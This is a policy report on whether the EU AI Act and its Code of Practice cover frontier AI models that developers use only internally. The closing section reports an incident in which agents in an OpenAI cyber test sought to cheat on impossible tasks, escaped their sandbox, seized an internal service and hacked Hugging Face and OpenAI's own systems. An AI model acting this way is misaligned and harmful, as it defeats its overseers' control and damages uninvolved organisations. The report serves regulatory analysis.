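The British and American testing programmes are voluntary, but the EU AI Act is binding law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many systems. The Act's articles do not mention internal deployment by name, so whether the Act applies to a model used only internally depends on a few definitions that people interpret differently.

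The answer also depends on where the model and its output are used. If a US company's staff use a model only in California, and nobody uses its output in the EU, the Act almost certainly does not apply. If staff in Dublin use it, the Act probably covers the AI system they work with. The dispute is about whether the Act also covers the model inside that system, which matters because the duties to test for dangerous capabilities fall on model developers.

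### What the 2026 amendments changed

The version of the Act in force is the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which combines the original Act of June 2024 with amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the first chapter of the consolidated text.

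The Digital Omnibus on AI amended Articles 2 and 3 of the Act, but not the parts relevant here. In Article 2, on the Act's scope, the changes concern products with their own EU safety laws, personal data, and overlaps between the Act and other product rules. In Article 3, on definitions, lawmakers rewrote "safety component" and added two categories of smaller company. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's mark-up, shows no change to the definitions of marketing a system or putting it into service, or to the exemptions for research. Lawyers' arguments about the 2024 text therefore still apply.

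One amendment bears indirectly on the question. It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, sole responsibility for many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. According to the package's Recital 31, this responsibility extends to deployers (the bodies that use a system) "within the same undertaking". Lawmakers evidently accepted that a developer and a deployer can belong to the same business, as they do in internal deployment. But the amendment only determines which authority supervises systems the Act already covers, and the recital's wording could equally describe a subsidiary using a product that is on general sale.

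### Why systems and models have different triggers

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, but for GPAI models it mentions only placing on the market. The dispute over models used only internally stems from this difference.

"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. Article 3(10) defines "making available" as supply "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, either to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the Union, and its definition does not mention models.

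Staff nearly always use a model as part of an AI system, but the Act's stricter rules for AI systems mostly apply to listed high-risk uses, and automated AI research is not one of them. A company whose research agent counted only as an AI system might have little to do beyond supporting its staff's understanding of AI. The duties to evaluate a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft apply to GPAI models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any GPAI model trained with more than 10^25 operations. To apply those duties to an internal-only model, a regulator has to show that the developer placed the model itself on the market.

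### The case for coverage

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) gives the most detailed argument. Pistillo calls the question open but concludes that internal deployment in the EU does trigger the Act, with a narrow exception for scientific research. He also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier version of his analysis. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), written after OpenAI disclosed the role of an internal-only model in the Hugging Face break-in, is more cautious. Andrš concludes that unreleased models may fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope". She considers the question especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves.

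Pistillo begins with Article 3(11), under which putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws use it to mean making something available. The Act's definition of an AI system also does not distinguish between systems for customers and systems for staff. A developer that gives its Dublin engineers a new coding agent therefore seems to put that agent into service, even if the developer is based in California.

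Two details fit internal tools less well, but neither is a serious obstacle. A provider must put the system into service "under its own name or trademark", and an experimental agent may have only a code name. The Act also bases a system's intended purpose on its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and an internal tool may have very little of these. Pistillo argues that if a company means its staff to use a system, that is the intended purpose, and a court would be unlikely to reward a developer for writing no documentation.

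Under Article 2(1)(b), the Act also applies to deployers established or located in the Union. A deployer is any body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The definition has no exception for a company that uses its own system, and it applies wherever the system was built. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer whose technical staff in the EU use a coding agent built overseas. He suggests that the staff themselves might count as deployers, but the company seems the more natural candidate because the staff use the agent under its authority.

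Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Output includes content, predictions, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo imagines a company that builds a research system outside the EU, uses it there to speed up AI research, and sends the results to colleagues in the EU, who use them in their work. On his reading, the Act applies to the system even though nobody in the EU uses it directly.

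These three routes cover only the AI system. To extend the argument to the model, Pistillo relies on Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. Under that recital, when a provider builds its own GPAI model into its own AI system and then markets the system or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this a "hidden but significant legal fiction". If a company's own use of the system in Dublin counts as putting it into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market, even though no customer has seen it.

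The rule would cover most internal use that matters. A model can do little research until the company connects it to code, computing power and tools, and those connections make it part of an AI system. The rule would exclude only a model that nobody had built into a working system.

Pistillo also offers a more direct argument, though he finds it less persuasive. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation law extends the term to goods for use in a trader's own business. If "commercial activity" is as broad in the AI Act, a company could place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff for work. Pistillo admits that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of "market". It would also leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and the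 drafters presumably had a reason to use two terms.

Pistillo's last argument is that if internal GPAI models were exempt along with the systems built on them, the Act would cover a company's internal use of narrower AI models but not of its most capable ones. This seems strange, though not absurd, for a law that singles out GPAI models for their systemic risk. Pistillo himself cites a legal commentary that describes the rules for GPAI models as a "light" version of those for AI systems, so lawmakers may have intended to intervene less.

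### The case against coverage

The opposing argument starts from the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which refers to both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only to placing on the market for GPAI models. Courts usually assume that such choices are deliberate. Pistillo suggests that lawmakers may have seen no need to mention putting a model into service, because a model enters service only as part of a system. That is possible, but it means reading into the provision something that lawmakers left out.

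The definition of a GPAI model creates a further difficulty, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that this exclusion covers its internal-only model, since the company uses the model for research and development and has never placed it on the market. On this reading, the model is not legally a GPAI model, however capable it is, and none of the duties for GPAI models apply.

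Supporters of coverage have two replies. The first is that Recital 97 describes the exclusion more narrowly than the article does, limiting it to models whose "sole purpose" before marketing is research, development and prototyping. A model that also drafts contracts or helps the finance department would not qualify. The second is that the exclusion ends once the developer places the model on the market, which under the own-system rule happens when staff start using it as part of a system. Both replies depend on the recital's legal force, because the words "sole purpose" and the own-system rule appear in the recital but not in the article.

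Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company both develops and puts into service only for scientific research. A frontier model rarely qualifies, because companies train it to do many things and often sell a version of it later. Even a model that OpenAI's staff used only to prove theorems might not qualify if OpenAI had trained it for general use. The exemption leaves some room for argument because it covers "AI systems or AI models". Pistillo notes that a company might build a purely scientific system around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system alone.

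The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented research", so Pistillo looks for a dividing line in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes between the same two activities. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. Applied to AI, this distinction would exempt small experiments, such as training a deliberately deceptive model to see whether safety training can correct it, but not an agent that makes training runs more efficient.

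This comparison is useful but not decisive. Some clearly scientific projects are also very large, such as the Large Hadron Collider, as Pistillo acknowledges. EU data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A developer could argue that automated AI research is science in this sense, but it would still have to explain why improving its next commercial model was not product-oriented. That seems difficult for most of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic now give their agents.

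Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a company markets them or puts them into service. Pistillo thinks this confirms his view, because he reads the exemption as covering the work of building a model and ending when the company starts to use it, including internally. On that reading, the exemption would end roughly where OpenAI draws the line between research and internal deployment.

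Under Recital 25, any AI system that a company uses to conduct research and development "should remain subject" to the Act, unless the system was built solely for science. This counts against exempting an internal model because it helps build its successor. A developer might argue that the model's work is part of a development activity "regarding" the successor, which nobody has marketed or put into service yet, but the older model is already in use as a tool.

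It is hard to decide when development ends. Anthropic's staff used successive snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in its training, and more employees did so over time. A company can describe such use as either testing or ordinary work. The Act limits this freedom slightly, because Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo considers it unclear which pre-deployment activities the exemption covers.

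### Recital 97's exception for internal processes

Recital 97 contains the own-system rule, but it also contains an exception that a developer could use against it. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duties for GPAI models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as no product or service it offers to others depends on them in an essential way and nobody's rights are affected. Pistillo quotes the exception in a footnote but does not test it, which leaves a gap in his case because this passage deals most directly with internal use.

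The condition about products is hard to apply to automated AI research. A model that filters harmful requests to a chatbot is clearly essential to the service. A research agent's connection to the customer is less direct, since it works on a product that may not exist for months. The developer can argue that such agents are useful but not essential, because people built earlier models without them and could do so again, only more slowly.

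That argument was more convincing when agents did little of the research. They now do a substantial share of it at both OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that agents are becoming part of how the companies make their products, as machine tools are part of making cars, although the companies might still be able to manage without them. Research for the next commercial model therefore probably fails the condition, while an isolated project in pure mathematics probably meets it. A court would also have to decide whether the product must already exist, which Recital 97 leaves open.

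Whether an agent meets the condition about people's rights depends more on what it can access. The Slack messages that OpenAI's internal models can read contain information about employees, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Few agents with wide access would meet the condition if merely reading the messages "affects" that right, but many would if the right is affected only when the model makes a decision about someone. Recital 97 also doesn't specify whether to judge an agent by what its developer intends or by what happens when something goes wrong. An agent confined to anonymous experimental data is most likely to meet the condition, but many research agents have much wider access.

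A company that meets both conditions may still not be exempt. Under the next sentence of Recital 97, GPAI models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the Act's "relevant obligations". Most internal-only frontier models would pass the 10^25 threshold. Read together, the two sentences exempt ordinary models in internal use but not the most powerful ones.

A developer could argue that the "relevant obligations" are those that already apply to a model, and that none apply until it reaches the market. The sentence would then lose most of its effect. It reads more naturally as a limit on the exception, since it comes directly after the exception and gives the models' "potential significantly negative effects" as the reason. But limiting an exception does not by itself bring a model under the Act, so a regulator would still need to show that the developer had placed the model on the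 market.

### How the Commission reads the Act

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, treat some internal use as placing a model on the market. The list of examples reproduced by the law firm Freshfields includes using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of natural persons in the Union. It also includes more familiar cases, such as offering a model through an online interface or a mobile app.

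The Commission has in effect turned the exception in Recital 97 into a positive rule. The recital exempts a company from the duties if its internal process is inessential and affects nobody's rights, while under the guidelines the company places the model on the market if the process is essential or affects rights. This is a sensible inference, because an exception for harmless, inessential uses would serve little purpose if internal use could never count as placing a model on the market. But it does not follow automatically, since exempting some internal uses does not prove that the Act covers all the others.

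Pistillo cites the guidelines to support his broad interpretation of "placing on the market", which would cover nearly any business use, but the guidelines are narrower. A company that let its staff try a model on inessential tasks, without affecting anyone's rights, would not match the Commission's example. The guidelines therefore support his interpretation most where agents do work that a commercial product depends on.

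According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines, while judging each case separately. A developer that relies on a narrower reading of the Act therefore risks a fine and a long court case, even if it eventually wins. In a September briefing, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warned that many of the issues most important to providers "remain unclear".

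Companies' conduct so far does not settle whether the Act applies to models used only internally. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but a company can have good reasons to inform a regulator without accepting that the Act covers every model it uses internally. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that incident reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

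### What a recital can and cannot do

Much of the dispute depends on Recital 97, so its legal status matters. Recitals state why lawmakers adopted a law. They "do not bind on their own", as the guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule. He also cites a line of cases from 1998 to 2026 for the principle that a recital cannot depart from the law's provisions.

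Pistillo applies this principle to Recital 109, which seems to exempt anyone who develops or uses a model for scientific research. Article 2(6) exempts a company only if it does both, and Pistillo concludes that the article prevails. His opponents can apply the same principle to Recital 97. They can argue that if placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially to others, a recital cannot extend the term to a model that never leaves the company.

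Whether this argument succeeds depends on how much room the articles leave for interpretation. Article 3(10) refers to supply for "use on the Union market" in the course of a commercial activity, and does not expressly require a buyer or an outside recipient. If those words can include a company's own business use, Recital 97 only helps to choose between two possible meanings, which is a legitimate use of a recital. If they cannot, the recital's own-system rule adds to the articles and a court should disregard it, at least for systems used only internally.

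The exception for internal processes has the same weakness. If the articles cover an internal model, a recital cannot exempt it, and if they do not, the company needs no exception. But if a court rejected both this exception and the own-system rule, a developer would lose little, because it could then rely on Articles 2(1)(a) and 3(63) alone. Those who argue that the Act covers internal models therefore need the recital more than developers do.

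The Act seems somewhat more likely than not to cover a powerful model that staff in the EU use to build commercial products, but a developer could contest this in good faith. The case for coverage fits Recital 97 as a whole better, and the authority that enforces the rules supports it. The case against coverage rests on a simpler reading of the articles.

### One model in four situations

Suppose a US company trains a model called Heron with more than 10^25 operations. It builds Heron into an agent that reads the company's code, runs experiments and helps develop the next model it will sell. Under the wide reading, Heron counts as marketed because of Recital 97's own-system rule. On the narrow reading, it doesn't count until the company supplies it to someone outside.

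| Who uses Heron | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Only staff in California, with no output used in the EU | System and model outside the Act | System and model outside the Act |
| (b) Staff in Dublin | System and model covered | System probably covered, model outside |
| (c) Staff in California, with output used in the EU | System covered, model doubtful | System probably covered, model outside |
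| (d) Selected partners in the EU | System and model covered | System and model covered |

**(a) California only.** The company has not supplied Heron on the Union market or put the agent into service there. It has no deployer in the Union, and nobody there uses the output. The own-system rule does not apply, because Article 3(11) covers own use only "in the Union". Article 2(1)(a) covers a model only if the company places the model itself on the Union market. The Commission might argue that Heron reached that market through a chatbot on sale in Europe, because it was essential to the chatbot, but work done in California on a different product is a weak basis for that argument. If the company later releases Heron in the EU, some of its duties will concern the period before release.

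**(b) Dublin.** If engineers in Dublin start using the agent in their daily work, the company appears to put it into service for its own use in the Union and to be a deployer there. On the wide reading, Heron counts as placed on the market. The exception for internal processes is unlikely to apply, because Heron's research is probably essential to a future product and its computing power suggests systemic risk. On the narrow reading, Heron remains a research model that the company has never marketed, whatever the agent's status.

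The company's structure could also matter. If the engineers work for a separate Irish subsidiary, the US parent supplies the agent to another legal person, which looks more like ordinary supply to a deployer. If Heron runs on servers in California and the engineers connect remotely, the company might deny that the use takes place in the Union. That would be hard to argue about people sitting in a Dublin office, although Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". The company could also switch off Dublin's access and return to the position in (a), which would reduce its legal duties without making Heron any safer.

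**(c) Output used in the EU.** In this case, only the Californian staff use the agent, but they send its research reports to colleagues in Dublin, who act on them. Article 2(1)(c) seems to cover the system. The company fits the definition of a deployer more easily than that of a provider. A provider must place a system on the market or put it into service, and a company's own use counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the Union. The definition of a deployer has no such limit.

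The Act is harder to apply to the model than to the system. Article 2(1)(c) mentions AI systems but not models, and the own-system rule applies only when the company markets the system or puts it into service, neither of which happens when it sends a report to Dublin. A regulator could rely on the Commission's example of essential internal processes, but it would need to explain how a model used entirely in California had become available on the Union market. Even for the system, the limits of "output" are unsettled. A report that the agent wrote clearly counts, but a new model that hundreds of people and agents spent months developing is a much less clear case. The Act would in any case apply separately to that new model when the company released it in Europe.

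**(d) Selected partners.** This case is the easiest to decide if any partner is in the EU, because supplying Heron commercially to even one EU partner would place it on the market. The Act does not require a public launch, a minimum number of customers or a payment. Giving a few European banks access through a private interface would be enough. So would copying Heron onto a customer's own servers, which is another of the Commission's examples. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 to its Project Glasswing partners would have counted if even one of them received the model for commercial use in the EU.

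If all the partners are in the United States, the company has not supplied Heron on the Union market, and whether the Act applies depends again on where the company's own staff work and where people use the output. If a European partner receives Heron only to test it, before any marketing or use, the company could rely on Article 2(8), which exempts testing at that stage. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the company may lose it if the partner tries Heron on its live systems.

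## What the EU rules require before release

A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU has duties under the EU AI Act throughout the months when only its staff can use the model, and the earliest can arise before training starts. Most of these duties depend on the plan to sell, so the Commission may learn very little about a model that the developer intends to keep in-house. Whether the Act covers a model that never leaves its developer is a separate question, but people often confuse it with these duties because both concern the time when only staff have access.

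### Notification and the duties in Articles 51 to 55

Article 51 classifies a GPAI model as one with systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model above the 10^25 threshold. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under the text in force, published by the Commission as *Article 52*, the two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met".

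Companies usually know early whether a model will cross the threshold, because they have to reserve computing power well in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, therefore tell companies to estimate the total computing power before the large pre-training run. In this run, a model acquires its general capabilities from a very large body of data. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two-week notification period begins, so the Commission can learn of a model before it has been trained.

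The notification contains little more than the amount of computing power and the method of estimating it. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason. The company's duties continue while the Commission decides. If a company fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the company.

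Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 54 requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU before they market a model. Article 55 matters most for safety because it sets extra duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation and security.

### When a model's lifecycle begins

Under Recital 114, developers should manage systemic risks "along the entire model's lifecycle". In the Commission's view, the lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the same company. A snapshot that staff use in spring is therefore the same model as the version customers receive in autumn, and Article 55 applies to both.

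This view also covers some versions that customers never receive. If a company releases a model, trains it further and keeps the stronger version for its researchers, the European Commission still treats both versions as one model. The same applies to a helpful-only version of a released model. A new pre-training run starts a new lifecycle, though the Commission concedes that techniques such as distillation, in which one model learns from another, make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

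Article 52 can require a developer to give notice of a model still in training, which would make little sense if the Act did not cover that model until launch. Article 52 therefore fits the Commission's view better than the argument a developer could make that Article 55 applies only from launch, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before they reach the market. But the Commission's view has limits, as the transitional rules in its guidelines show. They refer to companies training a model "with a view to placing it on the market", which does not describe a company with no such plan.

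### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Article 55 gives few details. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies them in ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page.

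Signing the code of practice is voluntary. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

Companies that sign the code can demonstrate compliance more simply, although following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties, and the Commission expects them to explain how their own measures meet those duties, for example by comparing the measures with the code. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

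### Tests during development and the decision to proceed

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory assesses a model continuously throughout its lifecycle. During development, it can use "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at set trigger points. It chooses and justifies these points in its Safety and Security Framework, a general document on how it manages risk. The trigger points may depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, or which tools the model can use. A company could decide to test every model before giving it to staff, as METR recommended, but the chapter does not require this.

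The full assessment is due before the company places the model on the market. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must always consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, including through models that create or improve other models on their own
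- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Testers should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, about twice as long as the UK institute's standard test. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

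Measure 4.2 applies more directly to internal deployment. A signatory may continue to develop, market or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The chapter's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. A company that found the risks unacceptable therefore could not let its researchers keep using the model, even if it postponed the launch.

The weakness is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether a model meets them. A company may also decide to begin using a model internally based on the lighter tests alone, because the full assessment is not due until launch.

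The security commitment depends less on release. From development onwards, signatories must protect a model's weights until they delete them or publish them for download. For unreleased weights, the listed measures include a register of every device that stores a copy, encryption, and limits on how many people have access. The chapter also treats AI models as possible insider threats and calls for isolated environments to stop a model from copying its own weights elsewhere. Unlike testing at release, these rules address METR's concern about theft.

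### What the Model Report reveals

Commitment 7 requires signatories to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, a detailed safety document on the model, by the time they place the model on the market. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office can therefore receive the full report after customers have started using the model. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to launch.

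In the report, the company must also describe how it has used the model so far, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If the company has used a model internally for six months to write code and run experiments, the AI Office should learn about that work from the report, but only after it has happened.

Signatories must also outline how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ from current ones. An honest answer could reveal that a stronger internal model is already doing some of the research. But Samwald and colleagues ask only for a "high-level description", so the company would not have to provide that model's test results or explain what it can access.

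### Who decides whether a change is material

A model can become more dangerous after its assessment, for example when its developer trains it further, gives it new tools or lets it run for longer. Measure 7.6 requires the company to carry out a new full assessment and update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. Such grounds include serious incidents, near misses, and material changes in the model's capabilities or use.

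The company itself decides whether a change is material, and it does not need the AI Office to agree. It has a commercial reason to decide that a change is immaterial, because a full assessment takes weeks. The word "reasonable" sets an objective standard, and the AI Office can ask for the company's records and challenge the decision later, but only if it learns of the change.

The deadlines are also looser for internal use. A company that deliberately changes a model must complete the assessment and the update before putting the changed version on the market. If only its staff receive the changed version, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. The company could therefore connect the changed model to its internal code and training systems before finishing the new assessment.

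Signatories must also send the AI Office a new report at least every six months on models that are among their most capable on the market. This requirement does not depend on the company's view of what is material. They can skip the report if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, if they will market a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. The rule does not cover a stronger model that the company has never marketed.

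### Incident reports

Commitment 9 requires signatories to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", so an incident during training or internal use can count. The deadline for the first report runs from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
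| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights by a person or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must make the first report even if it has only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report includes an analysis of the root cause and any safeguards that failed.

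The chapter sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not. The company must consider them in its own assessments, and the AI Office may see them in a Model Report update or as part of a pattern in an incident report. If a security control stops a research agent from copying its weights, the AI Office may therefore not find out for months.

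### A model headed for market and a model kept inside

Two possible cases for Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, show the difference. In the first, the company plans from the start to sell Heron in the EU. In the second, the company never markets Heron, and the Act does not treat its internal use as placing it on the market.

| Stage | Heron planned for the EU market | Heron never marketed |
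|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Company estimates training compute and notifies the Commission | No clear duty to notify |
| Training and staff use | Lighter tests, protection of weights, incident reports | Company's own policies |
| Before launch | Full assessment and Model Report | No launch, so neither falls due |
| Later changes | New assessment if the change is material | Company's own policies |

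If Heron is used only inside the company, the AI Office may see only the company's general framework. Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework describes the company's risk levels, safeguards and trigger points, and includes an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. The company must consider the models it is developing and using when it writes the framework, but it does not have to list them, so an official could read the whole framework without learning that Heron exists.

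The code cannot close this gap. Its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a model outside the Act is also outside the code, even though the code refers repeatedly to "use". If a court accepts the wide reading, under which use by engineers in Dublin counts as placing Heron on the market, the full assessment would be due before they started using it, and the Model Report by the day they started.

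The company's plans can also change. If it notifies the Commission and then decides to keep Heron internal, the AI Office knows that the model exists, but the Model Report never becomes due. If the company trains Heron for internal use and decides a year later to sell it, the duties before launch apply from then on. The Model Report would have to describe that year of internal use, but it would be too late to run the tests that the company should have done during it.

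### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92, and require safeguards or a recall under Article 93. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

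Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This fits the Commission's view of the lifecycle, but it does not settle the dispute over the Act's scope, because the power applies only to models the Act covers. Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model achieves little if it was never on the market. An order to add safeguards would be more useful for a model in internal use.

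The AI Office also has limited staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it depends heavily on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through, complained that in July the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. A whistleblower may be its best chance of hearing about a model that a company has not notified it about.

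On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents such developers. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

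In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. The requests concerned incidents in which the companies' agents had broken into outside organisations, and followed the AI Office's finding that the companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones. An OpenAI research model with no planned release carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, so these requests are the closest the AI Office has publicly come to using its powers on an internal-only model.

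The requests have not settled whether those powers apply. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the powers extend, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from testing. If the AI Office imposed a fine, the company would have a strong reason to contest it by arguing that the powers do not apply.

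Bloomberg reported in early December that the AI Office could open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Any case would probably have to establish which versions of the models the companies had made available in the EU, a question the Commission declined to answer in September.

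## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly known and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. It is also the clearest real case so far for judging whether testing programmes and laws cover models used only inside the company that built them.

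### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs it in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat. They exchanged notes through a shared internal service, used it to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face in search of material that would help them pass.

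| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without authorisation | An internal team noticed at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
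| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on 19 July led staff to the Hugging Face connection a day later |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. By the time OpenAI realised that its models were involved, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

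### The status of the models

OpenAI's first statement, quoted by KQED, attributed the attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". In August OpenAI described the more capable model as a prototype "not intended for release". The difference matters because a rule triggered by release would eventually apply to a pre-release model, but not to a prototype that is never released.

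According to OpenAI's August account, a small number of its staff used the prototype for internal research. The model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial model, but the agents in the test ran a version with reduced safeguards. These agents played a smaller part, but one ran code on a Hugging Face server and others read private data. A third model, also not intended for release, was involved in the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to launch, but had received different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

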